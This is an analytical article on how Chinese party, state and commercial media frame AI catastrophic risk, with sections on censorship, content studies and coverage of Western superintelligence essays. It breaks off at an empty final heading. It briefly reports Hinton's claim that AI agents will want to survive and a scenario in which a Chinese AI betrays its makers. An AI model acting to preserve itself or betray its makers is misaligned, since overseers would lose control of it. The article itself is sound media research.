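# How Chinese media frame AI catastrophic risk and military AI accidents

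## Which Chinese outlets cover AI risk, and what is a media frame?

Chinese newspapers, news sites and social media accounts regularly discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) might do serious harm. The material ranges from commentaries in Communist Party newspapers to long articles on WeChat, China's most popular social media app. Much of it relays warnings from American researchers and companies that AI could escape human control. Some of it covers more immediate harms from AI in war, such as a drone picking the wrong target or targeting software giving an officer bad advice. The Party supervises all these outlets, but some far more closely than others, so readers need to know who published an article to judge what it signifies.

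Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or nuclear war. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which AI causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. A military AI accident is unintended harm in which an AI system used by armed forces played a part, or reportedly did. These accidents are usually far smaller than a catastrophe, though one could become a catastrophe if, for example, a misfire between nuclear powers started a war. A newspaper can still cover dozens of accidents without suggesting that humanity is in danger.

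Chinese terms for AI risk do not match English ones word for word. *Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", refers to a system that no longer acts as people intend, or that people can no longer supervise or stop, though Chinese and American writers may not always mean the same thing by it. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is an official requirement for AI, and can refer to technical, political or national control. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a headline about AI *anquan* may concern a model behaving in unintended ways or a foreign hacker. Officials combined *anquan* and *kekong* years before ChatGPT. China's 2017 rules for internet news require news sites to have *anquan kekong* technical safeguards. DigiChina's English translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translates the phrase as "secure and reliable" in one article and "secure and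 controllable" in another.

### Frames

Every reporter leaves most things out. A frame is the pattern in what the reporter keeps and stresses. The American communication scholar Robert Entman gave the idea its standard form. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described it as selection plus salience: a writer picks out some aspects of events, makes them more noticeable or memorable, and so promotes one reading of them. A frame can do four things:

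- define a problem (what is happening, and at what cost);
- diagnose its cause;
- make a moral judgement;
- suggest a remedy.

One sentence may do several of these jobs, and a text need not do all four.

Suppose an army's surveillance drone loses its signal and crashes into a farmhouse. One reporter writes that the army is flying unsafe drones, that the contractor skipped tests, that this was negligent, and that the army should ground the fleet. Another reporter, with the same facts, writes that the enemy is attacking drones over populated areas, that its jamming brought this one down, that jamming above villages is reckless, and that the army needs drones that can fly without a signal. Neither reporter has lied, but the first remedy would take AI out of the air, while the second would give it more independence.

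To show that such choices matter, Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when the same options were described as 400 people dying for certain and a two-in-three chance of all 600 dying.

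A frame's omissions matter as much as its emphasis. Entman's example was US news before the 1991 Gulf War, which presented a choice between war now and sanctions with war later. Hardly anyone in that coverage argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A narrow range of remedies is therefore not by itself a sign of censorship. To tell whether censorship explains it in Chinese coverage, one has to look at the outlet and the rules it works under.

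### The outlets

| Layer | Examples | Owner | Main readers | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party organs | People's Daily, Xinhua, PLA Daily | The Party's Central Committee; the State Council (China's cabinet); the Central Military Commission | Officials, Party members, soldiers, other newsrooms | The Party's Publicity Department; for PLA Daily, the military's Political Work Department |
| State-owned outlets with a market audience | Global Times and its site Huanqiu; The Paper (澎湃新闻) | The People's Daily group; a Shanghai state media group | General readers, mostly online | The parent group and the Party's propaganda officials |
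| Commercial finance and technology media | Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), Caixin, Sina | Private companies | Investors and professionals | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator |
| WeChat accounts | AI Era (新智元), Synced (机器之心) | Private media companies | People who work in AI or follow it | Tencent, which owns WeChat, and the CAC |
| Question-and-answer site | Zhihu (知乎) | A private company with shares on the stock market | Technology workers, students, other educated users | Zhihu's moderators and the CAC |

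A party organ is a newspaper or news agency that speaks for a Party or state body, and informing readers is only part of its work. China Media Project (2025), a research group, interpreted the People's Daily front page of 21 August 2025, which covered Xi Jinping's arrival in Tibet, as a display of power. Xi's name appeared five times, where an ordinary newspaper would have needed only one headline. Other newsrooms take their tone from People's Daily, according to *Understanding the audience in framing research*, a study of Chinese reporting on HIV. Each organ also reflects its own institution's concerns. In June 2026 the trade unions' paper, Workers' Daily, urged regulators to protect employees from AI and warned that 70 million jobs face displacement, according to *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026). PLA Daily speaks for the commanders of the People's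 Liberation Army (PLA), and its writers approach AI with military concerns.

Global Times and The Paper belong to the state too, but they compete for clicks, Global Times with combative foreign news and The Paper with general reporting for an urban audience. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, reported on mainland coverage of four Western essays on advanced AI. The Paper picked up two of them: "AI 2027", a scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic. A state-backed think tank discussed a third. Otherwise, the essays reached Chinese readers through commercial sites and social media.

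On WeChat, individuals and organisations can open a "public account" and send articles to subscribers. The app had over 1.2 billion monthly users in 2020 and about 8.5 million such accounts, according to *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021). AI Era and Synced each have millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly carry their articles. In Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample of posts on AI ethics up to 2020, academics wrote 47% of the WeChat articles, while members of the general public wrote 65% of the posts on Zhihu. Government bodies and their affiliates wrote under 1% of the Zhihu posts. Duff found that Zhihu threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

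### Licences, scripts and self-censorship

The 2017 rules determine who may report news. They define news as reporting and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and "other such" public affairs, along with sudden incidents. Anyone who publishes news online, including on a public account, needs a licence, and WeChat's *Policy and Regulation Basis* passes this requirement on to users. Only official news organisations, and bodies that they or the propaganda departments control, can get a licence to gather news. Private capital may not take part in newsgathering. The definition doesn't mention technology, but "other such" public affairs could include it. In practice, AI Era seems free to summarise an American essay on superintelligence, but the rules give it no right to send a reporter to a drone crash.

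In March 2019 a Shanghai regulator fined Wallstreetcn's private operator for publishing news without a licence, according to Yicai Global's *China Suspends Popular Financial News App Wallstreetcn Over Violations*. Xie's *China’s internet censor shuts financial news aggregator wallstreetcn.com* reports an order that June to cut off the app for severe violations of cybersecurity law. The company promised to examine its own conduct, and the app later returned. After Amodei's essay came out in January 2026, Wallstreetcn ran a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual editors and contributors most likely made cuts of this sort themselves, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some Chinese writers did discuss the passages about their country. The 2019 closure gave Wallstreetcn's editors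 reason to be careful, though it may have nothing to do with the missing paragraph.

The regulator worries about reposting as well as unlicensed newsgathering. Portals and apps may republish news only from sources on a CAC list, which first appeared in 2016. The list is meant to control the political content of news at its source, before it spreads, according to China Media Project (2021). The 2021 list had 1,358 names, nearly four times as many as the first, but it dropped Caixin, the privately funded magazine that AP called "a rare independent voice". By 2025 there were 1,459. Most of the additions were local government platforms, and Sanlian Life Weekly was removed after publishing investigations of flooding in Beijing and of arrests across provincial lines, according to Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout*. A magazine off the list can still publish, and observers who spoke to Zheng, of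 the South China Morning Post, in 2021 expected little harm to the few that were dropped. They may have underestimated the harm, since stories from small sites reach the whole country when big portals repost them, as *From platform carnival to official discourse*, a 2026 paper on Chinese online news, describes.

The Chinese government writes some newspaper articles itself. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated how many by looking for days when ten or more of 46 newspapers printed nearly the same text. They checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief on the study from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, these scripts made up 6.1% of articles in Party newspapers in 2012 and 7.8% in 2022. On front pages, the share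 rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. The share also varied widely by subject, with scripts accounting for 40.6% of articles on diplomacy, 9.8% of those on crises and 0.8% of business news. A report on China's proposals for governing AI worldwide is therefore much more likely to be scripted than a review of a new chatbot is.

Accident coverage has followed its own routine since 2008. Officials order commercial reporters away from the scene, Xinhua issues the authorised account and the other outlets reprint it. *Breaking Beijing's Script* (Parete, 2025) describes a case from May 2025, when four tour boats capsized in Guizhou province and at least ten people died. Xinhua's release that day led with Xi's instructions for the rescue. The routine did not fully control coverage in this case, because a Shanghai outlet reported the next day that managers at the site had ignored a weather alert.

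Officials also give some of their guidance in public. At a forum in May 2026, Mo Gaoyi, a deputy head of the Publicity Department, asked mainstream media to promote China's proposals for global AI governance. The dangers he named, as listed in *Media urged to embrace AI* (Cao, 2026), were deepfakes, data poisoning, algorithmic black boxes, privacy breaches and cyberattacks, and did not include loss of control.

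Chinese journalists usually censor themselves without being ordered to. Tian Yu, writing for China Media Project, collected accounts from journalists who cover China's weak economy. One had proposed a story on unsold flats going at half price, and the editor asked whether it could be about "policy support" instead. Another said that reporters simply know to avoid words such as "slump" and "collapse". These journalists cover property and jobs, and technology writers may not avoid the same words, but they have the same regulator. In 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against content that spreads panic or exaggerates negative feeling, as Index on Censorship described. Within a week, four influencers, each with tens of millions of followers, had lost their accounts, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). An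 article predicting the end of humanity could easily count as spreading panic, but Duff could still collect dozens of articles on such predictions months later, which suggests that the censors have not so far treated them that way.

Military content falls under separate rules, which since March 2025 have forbidden anyone to post unpublished information about the development, testing or performance of Chinese weapons. In an emergency involving the military, platforms must "release and repost authoritative information" (Jiang 2025, *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled*). According to Jamestown Foundation's *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, ten state and military bodies signed the rules, which also require military sites to employ politically reliable editors. By August 2025 the CAC was publicising cases against individual accounts (Digital Policy Alert,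 *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical cases following investigation*).

### What published text can show

An article in People's Daily or PLA Daily is good evidence of what an institution authorises. An article on a private WeChat account is evidence only that the censors tolerate it or have not yet noticed it. The longer a widely read article stays up, the stronger the evidence that they tolerate it. The number of articles is a poor guide in both cases; for example, fifty newspapers printing the same Xinhua text amount to one government statement.

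Officials' private beliefs are much harder to determine. An editor may print a warning about AI because a leader fears AI, or because the warning suits a campaign against a foreign rival. The amount of coverage can also depend on things that have little to do with its subject. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied more than a million People's Daily articles from 1993 to 2022 and found that foreign coverage depended partly on domestic politics. In a leader's second term, the leader's own commentary on foreign affairs displaced foreign coverage. A jump in articles about AI risk might likewise reflect the political calendar more than alarm about AI.

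A text also doesn't show what its readers believe. Entman warned that a frame in a text won't necessarily influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to what they read. View counts show only that people opened an article, so researchers have to ask readers what they believe, as in the HIV study.

A lack of Chinese coverage of military AI accidents is hard to interpret. If a PLA drone killed its own operators, the 2025 rules would keep the story off every Chinese site until the military chose to release it. Until then, the published record would look the same as if no accident had happened.

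## What have content studies of Chinese AI coverage found?

Scholars have mostly found Chinese coverage of AI to be optimistic. Journalists and social media users write about growth, industry and national achievement. The dangers they discuss are usually lost jobs, lost privacy or misuse, and less often AI escaping human control. The research supporting these findings is limited. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 8.4% covered China, and only 3.2%, across all countries, analysed news media. Emma Lupano, a specialist in Chinese media, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Perception* (Lupano and Orrù, 2025) that most research on AI in Chinese news has come from outside China.

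### Before ChatGPT

Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI*, studied 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018, drawn from the People's Daily website and WeChat public accounts. They found little difference between the two, although they had expected to find people challenging the official view on WeChat. On both, companies and government bodies dominated the discussion, which was mostly about the economic potential of AI. Evaluations were strongly positive, and there was little critical debate.

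Censorship may explain some of this agreement, but so may commercial interests. Technology companies were among the main voices on WeChat, and a company that sells facial recognition has little reason to publish doubts about it. British coverage leaned the same way, though Britain has no comparable censorship. According to 2018 research cited by Lupano, industry led the UK media debate about AI and tilted it towards portrayals that suited investors.

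Mao and Shi-Kupfer covered many of the same years and found far more worry. Their sample has 395 WeChat articles and 372 posts from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, dating from 2014 through 2020. They read each text and recorded whether the writer treated AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. On WeChat, 27.1% of articles stressed risks, 7.1% stressed benefits and 37.7% described both. On Zhihu, 38.7% of posts stressed risks and 19.4% stressed benefits.

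The two studies are compatible. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for the phrases "AI ethics" and "AI morality" and discarded plain news reports, so they collected texts by people who already wanted to discuss problems. Their percentages show what those people worried about, while Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that such people were a small part of the conversation. The table gives each concern's share of all concerns on the two platforms.

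| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible when AI fails | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Humanity and human nature | 10.3% | 9.1% (probably a misprint) |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

The 9.1% figure for the future of humanity is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Mao and Shi-Kupfer write that jobs came second on Zhihu, at 11.7%, and that its users put special emphasis on the future of humanity. That topic therefore probably came first, with a share above 11.7%. But the category is much broader than existential risk. It includes the fear that AI could surpass and threaten the human race, which was most common on Zhihu before 2018 and often came from science fiction. It also includes the fear that machines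 will take the human touch out of nursing and teaching.

WeChat texts also recommended remedies more often than Zhihu posts did (63.5% versus 14.2%). The most common recommendation on WeChat was laws and standards from the state, while on Zhihu it was that people should learn to adapt.

WeChat authors relied heavily on foreign material. About two thirds of the articles cited American or European sources. They cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics more often than any other set of principles. Writers on biased AI described an Amazon hiring algorithm that favoured men and a Google system that labelled dark-skinned people as apes. Their only Chinese examples of discriminatory AI were commercial platforms that charge some customers more than others. Foreign examples are safer to publish in China, though in those years they were often also the best documented.

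### Fear on CGTN

Chinese state media also discuss the dangers of AI with foreign audiences. In a study summarised by Lupano, van Noort found that fear, hope and pride were the three main emotions in videos about AI from CGTN, the state broadcaster for viewers abroad.

The study covers 50 English-language videos from CGTN's YouTube channel, the first results of a search for "Artificial Intelligence" on 11 March 2021. The oldest was from 2016. Presenters and guests expressed hope that China would catch up with the United States, and pride in Chinese companies and their products. Fear came up in two ways. Presenters portrayed Americans as frightened of China's progress, and dismissed the idea that China was a threat. Presenters and guests also discussed the dangers of AI itself, mainly job losses and the privacy of personal data, and occasionally deepfakes and military uses. Van Noort cites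 more than a dozen of the videos for these discussions of danger.

CGTN often paired risks with reassurance. Videos acknowledged worries about facial recognition, for example, and then described how it finds missing people and catches criminals. One entrepreneur mentioned the belief that AI will get out of control, but went straight on to fears of job losses and said that workers had found new jobs after earlier inventions. Van Noort did not count how many videos raised each risk, and YouTube's search ranking determined the sample, so the study is not evidence of how common such discussions were. The videos are in English, and their main audience is outside mainland China.

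### People's Daily and Caixin after ChatGPT

Articles about AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lupano studied the following year's commentaries, 26 from People's Daily and 47 from Caixin's privately funded weekly magazine. She sorted them into five frames that scholars had first used to study European political news: conflict, human impact, responsibility, morality and economic consequences.

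The most common frame in People's Daily was responsibility, and the responsible actor was usually the government. These commentaries describe officials helping small companies, cooperating with other countries and planning the robotics industry. The human-impact pieces mostly expressed wonder at the technology. One described a robot that peeled the shell off a raw quail egg without breaking the thin membrane. Lupano notes that such stories leave out unemployment and loss of control. Only one of the 26 commentaries used the morality frame, and none used the conflict frame. The morality commentary warned that AI must not impersonate doctors, then praised Beijing's health commission for regulating online medicine.

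Caixin's commentators used all five frames, most often economic and human impact. One argued that ChatGPT could destroy jobs, including well-paid ones, faster than earlier waves of automation had. Another warned that a country that treated AI purely as a technology war might win that war and bring disaster on humanity. A third imagined Hitler assembling a team in a Berlin bunker to build AI. Only a few of these writers presented the Party as the institution that could manage the danger, or China as more considerate than the United States.

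People's Daily and Caixin agreed that China should develop AI. They differed mainly over how to address its problems. People's Daily commentators usually described the state as already dealing with the problems they raised, whereas Caixin commentators could leave problems unsolved. Neither publication mentioned AI's environmental harm, and both largely overlooked the power of monopolies.

The Party newspaper's optimism partly follows government instructions. In its 2017 national AI plan, the government told the media to publicise advances promptly, so that support for AI's "healthy development" would become a consensus, and to guide public opinion on AI's social and legal challenges.

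Lupano calls her findings preliminary. She studied opinion pieces, in which Chinese writers have more freedom than in news reports, and Caixin is unusually independent. Coverage on a commercial portal such as Sina might be much more like that in People's Daily.

### Anger on Weibo

Chinese social media users' early enthusiasm for ChatGPT seems to have gradually given way to concern as they got used to chatbots, according to a study by Liu and Lyu that Biały and colleagues describe. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on the microblogging platform Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly posted about complying with the rules, while ordinary users responded with satire, outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of creative work. A campaign about cheating with AI drew 2.3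 billion views, and Zhang argues that it contributed to national reforms of academic integrity in 2024. However, its influence is hard to establish because education officials had their own reasons to act against cheating.

Zhang also reports that posts about "existential or justice-oriented concerns" drew up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts that followed official policy. That category combines fears for humanity's survival with complaints about unfairness, so the higher engagement may not reflect interest in warnings of catastrophe. Accounts with a gold badge, which Weibo gives to popular individuals, averaged 117.95 likes per post. This is also 7.3 times the average of 16.09 for accounts with a blue badge, which belong to organisations. Celebrities tend to get more likes than institutions whatever they write about, so the subject of the posts may explain only part of the difference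 in engagement.

### How the methods miss or inflate risk

Zeng and colleagues used topic modelling, as did Zhang. In this method, software groups words that tend to occur together, and researchers then label the groups. The usual technique, latent Dirichlet allocation, gives each article a share of every topic, with the shares adding up to 1. Zeng and colleagues measured a frame by adding up the shares of its topics. For example, an article with shares of 0.5 for investment, 0.3 for start-ups and 0.2 for robot ethics would score 0.8 (0.5 + 0.3) on the economic frame.

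Topic modeling works well for subjects that fill thousands of articles and badly for rare ones. A few hundred warnings about loss of control among 140,000 articles may never form their own topic, so the software spreads them across others, such as robots or science fiction. Researchers also often delete the rarest words before they start, as Zeng and colleagues did. Their model produced no prevalent social or ethical topic for People's Daily Online, so they had no score for that frame, but the site may still have published some articles about ethics.

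Keyword counts are more likely to exaggerate risk. *Anquan* is one of the most frequent words in the official AI documents that Lupano analysed, but it has a double meaning, so many of those uses may have nothing to do with dangerous AI models. *Shikong*, the word for loss of control, also describes a car skidding off the road. Writers also sometimes mention a danger in order to dismiss it, and a keyword search would count those mentions as warnings. For example, one Caixin commentator described the belief that AI will replace humans in an unprecedented catastrophe as one of two extreme views.

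Measures of tone have a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues divided the number of positive words in each article by the number of negative words plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. By this measure, an article that describes three ways AI could go wrong and then praises the government's response at length would probably score as positive. Satire is even harder to measure because satirists often praise what they despise, and Zhang had to extend a standard list of emotional words to detect it.

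Hand coding can distinguish a warning from a dismissal, but its results depend on the categories researchers choose. Mao and Shi-Kupfer had no separate category for loss of control. They put posts about AI overtaking the human race under concerns for humanity, along with complaints about impersonal nursing. They put posts about a self-aware AI manipulating people under human autonomy, along with posts about doctors relying too much on software. Using the concerns for humanity category to measure existential fear would therefore include the nursing complaints and miss the posts about manipulation. Lupano's five frames have the same problem, since unemployment and extinction could both count as human impact.

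Small samples also leave room for personal judgement. Mao and Shi-Kupfer compared their coding on 20 texts from each platform, and then each seems to have coded one platform alone. If so, some of the contrast between WeChat and Zhihu may come from differences in how the two of them coded. The best remedy would be to combine computer searches with human reading. A computer could search a large archive for possible warnings, and two or more people could then read a random sample of the results and a sample of the texts it rejected.

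### Which risks come up most

These scholars used different categories, so their results can't produce an exact ranking, but some worries recur much more than others. Roughly in order, they are:

1. **Jobs.** Job losses came second on Zhihu, were one of the two main worries on CGTN and featured prominently in Caixin. They mattered less to the academics and companies on WeChat.
2. **Privacy.** Privacy came second on WeChat and was CGTN's other main worry, though Zhihu users hardly mentioned it.
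3. **False or stolen content.** Misinformation, plagiarism and disputes over authorship were the main complaints of ordinary Weibo users after ChatGPT.
4. **Loss of control and threats to humanity.** Zhihu users often raised these before 2018, and some Caixin commentators did in 2023. People's Daily commentators seem to have avoided them.
5. **Military uses.** Autonomous weapons were the subject of 5% of the WeChat discussions about AI ethics, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer found almost nothing about military AI on Zhihu.

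The order of the first three is uncertain because it depends on how much weight one gives each platform. Fraud is missing from the list because none of these scholars reports a separate figure for it, which doesn't mean that Chinese media ignore it. The fourth-place ranking may also be out of date. Duff's collection of Chinese articles about Western essays shows that warnings about superintelligence now circulate widely, but he searched for them specifically, so the collection can't show their share of all AI coverage. Military risk may rank last partly because none of these scholars studied PLA Daily, where one would most expect to find it. Mao and Shi-Kupfer attribute the silence on Zhihu to users' lack of interest in subjects that seem remote from their lives, though caution about military topics could be another reason.

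Who speaks about AI in Chinese media also depends on the setting. Companies and officials dominated general coverage in Zeng and colleagues' sample, and CGTN relied on chief executives, developers and engineers to vouch for China's progress. Academics led the ethics debate on WeChat. Members of the public had a large role only on Zhihu and Weibo, where they could post for themselves. Lupano summarises a study of four British and American newspapers over 40 years, which also found that government agencies, big companies and research institutes crowded out ordinary citizens.

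Comparisons with other countries are rare. In another chapter of the same volume, De Masi and colleagues compare Chinese and Western media coverage of the metaverse, a shared virtual world. Chinese media largely present it as a source of growth and social harmony, while Western media focus on privacy, inequality and ethics. The metaverse is a different technology from a chatbot, though, and Western journalists may be more sceptical of it for reasons unrelated to AI.

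*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers far more countries. It analyses 42,853 news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, identified 47,731 separate statements of harm from AI in these articles. Societal risks ranked first, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. Since existential risk ranked fifth of six across the whole sample, its low position in Chinese coverage may not be unusual.

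However, Allaham and colleagues collected only articles in English. Their method would pick up an English-language newspaper in Beijing, but not the Chinese edition of People's Daily, Caixin's Chinese commentaries or anything in Chinese on WeChat.

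## How do Chinese outlets report claims that AI could end humanity?

Chinese technology and finance outlets usually relay Western warnings about human extinction accurately, without saying whether they agree. They report the same authors' statements about China less accurately. The main evidence for both habits is Duff's May 2026 study. The coverage grew more political that September, when the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development.

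### Four Western essays

Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. All four essays predict that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Share that mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its lead with an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Not given |
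| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Not given |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI, and defences against them | Over 20 | 18% |

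Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that total readership was probably over 1 million for "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. He suggests that Chinese interest in the subject is growing, perhaps because of the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. But "Superintelligence Strategy" came out only a month before "AI 2027" and drew far fewer articles, so an essay's style and topic also affect coverage. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage a year later because its author's hedge fund was making money.

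Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay they described, but neutral articles could still be dramatic. The WeChat account AI Era summarised Amodei's essay a day after it appeared and compared AI's power to a sword of Damocles over humanity. It also called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front had already gone over a cliff.

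Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Duff's figures imply that about half of the articles on the two less popular essays mentioned it. The gap between "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay may not reflect how sensitive each one is, because "AI 2027" tells the story of a race between the two countries and is hard to retell without naming them, whereas Amodei's list of risks still makes sense without China.

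### How the texts change

Amodei's essay warns that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Duff considers AI Era's summary of the essay faithful. Three other outlets changed what Amodei wrote about China's rulers. From the lightest change to the heaviest:

1. A technology account, 硅星GenAI, wrote about "misuse for seizing power" in general, without Amodei's explicit point about the Chinese government.
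2. A headhunting firm published a translation that replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".
3. Wallstreetcn cut the paragraph on the CCP altogether, but kept the general argument about authoritarian misuse.

Wallstreetcn told its readers that a government might use AI to oppress people, without saying which government worried Amodei most. In Entman's terms, its account includes the problem and the remedies but omits part of the diagnosis.

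*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of nine items from April 2025, traces how an altered account of the report spread across several sites. AI Era published "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" less than a day after "AI 2027" came out. Its timeline omits an entry between automated programming in early 2026 and job losses in late 2026, in which China recognizes the importance of advanced AI. AI Era also left out the rest of the Chinese plot, in which spies steal an American model and a Chinese AI betrays its makers. Sina Finance and then The Paper ran the same article. A smaller blog later repeated an error from its headline, which gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, so some writers were probably copying each other.

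The more complete versions had few readers. A post on the programming site Juejin, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", covered the race, the theft and even Taiwan, and had 24 views after two weeks. The blogger Liu Wei, who may not live in China, described the storyline about China in detail but called the country "East Big" (东大), a thin disguise. On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang kept the line about China waking up and joked that the country had woken up ahead of schedule.

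One of the study's examples is weaker. Someone uploaded only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the report's authors to the video site Bilibili. The upload left out the sections on China and on AI systems with the wrong goals, but it also left out a discussion of whether superintelligence could transform science, which is not a particularly sensitive topic. The uploader may simply have stopped early.

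### Who makes the cuts, and why

The variety of the changes supports Duff's view that individual writers and editors made them. An order from the censors would normally produce the same cut everywhere, but one outlet deleted a paragraph, another changed a noun and a third made a joke. The 2025 study also favours self-censorship, noting that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise crowds, which these articles were unlikely to do.

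The Paper was reprinting an article that AI Era had already cut, so no official needed to tell its editors to remove China from the timeline. The omission still looks more suspicious in The Paper because the outlet is state-owned, and its editors may have picked the article because it was politically safe.

Duff also suggests that Chinese readers care more about new technology than about rivalry between states. That could explain why so few outlets covered "Superintelligence Strategy", but not the change from "CCP" to "large state entities", which wouldn't make the text more interesting to readers. Zhihu users were also interested in the rivalry. Their thread on "AI 2027" soon passed 155,000 views, and many of the comments complained that the report was biased against China. Self-censorship therefore seems a better explanation for the changed wording, though audience taste may explain some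 of the choice of subjects.

### What the numbers leave open

Duff did not compare his 61 sources with ordinary AI news. If Chinese outlets had published 50,000 articles about AI over the same period, for example, his sources would make up about 0.1% of them. He also had no matching sample of American coverage. Journalists everywhere cut long essays, so without that comparison we can't tell how many of the omissions are peculiar to China.

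Duff calls the coverage "sympathetic", but he defines a neutral source as one that takes no position, so neutral coverage doesn't show agreement with the claims. An editor may run a summary because the author is famous or because frightening headlines attract readers.

Duff hopes that articles like these influence Chinese developers, but visitors to the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai found little sign of this. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that loss of control is "largely absent from lab priorities", though some Chinese safety institutions are paying it more attention. The laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance with government rules. Graylin relied on conversations rather than a survey, but his account suggests that developers can read AI Era regularly without changing how their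 companies train models.

### Hinton in Shanghai, Xue and Zeng in Washington

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. In July 2025, two days before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received him and other experts and told them that AI was a strategic priority for Shanghai's development, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025).

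Hinton's speech asked whether digital intelligence would replace biological intelligence. Jin and Qian (2025) led with the danger in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, an English report for the financial outlet Yicai, and quoted his argument that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. In *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态*, a Chinese report for China Electronics News, Song and Chen (宋 and 陈, 2025) used the speech to open a story about progress. Their headline was about AI reshaping industry, and they introduced Hinton through his history of the field, which he described as a contest between logic and learning.

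The next month Fortune China published Rogelberg's *人工智能教父:科技公司应赋予人工智能模型“母性本能”* (2025), a translation of an American article about Hinton's proposed remedy. Hinton wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it protects people as a mother protects a baby. His argument that people should stop trying to be in charge fits poorly with the official demand that AI be controllable.

Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, argued the opposite at a Shanghai conference in September 2025, saying that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were exaggerating it. The city government reported his speech as *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai government, 2025). The officials who hosted both men probably value the prestige of famous scientists more than any particular forecast.

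Chinese scientists have also given such warnings. In 2023 Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In an interview with Shen (沈, 2023) for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, he said that six months would not be long enough and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

On 29 April 2026 Zeng and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, joined a public discussion that US Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that Sanders said the rich were building "a runaway train with no brakes". *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (I-AIIG, 2026), from Xue's institute, described the event as a joint warning. Several Chinese sites ran a commentary that, according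 to Duff, stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including the Chinese guests.

### The calls to slow down

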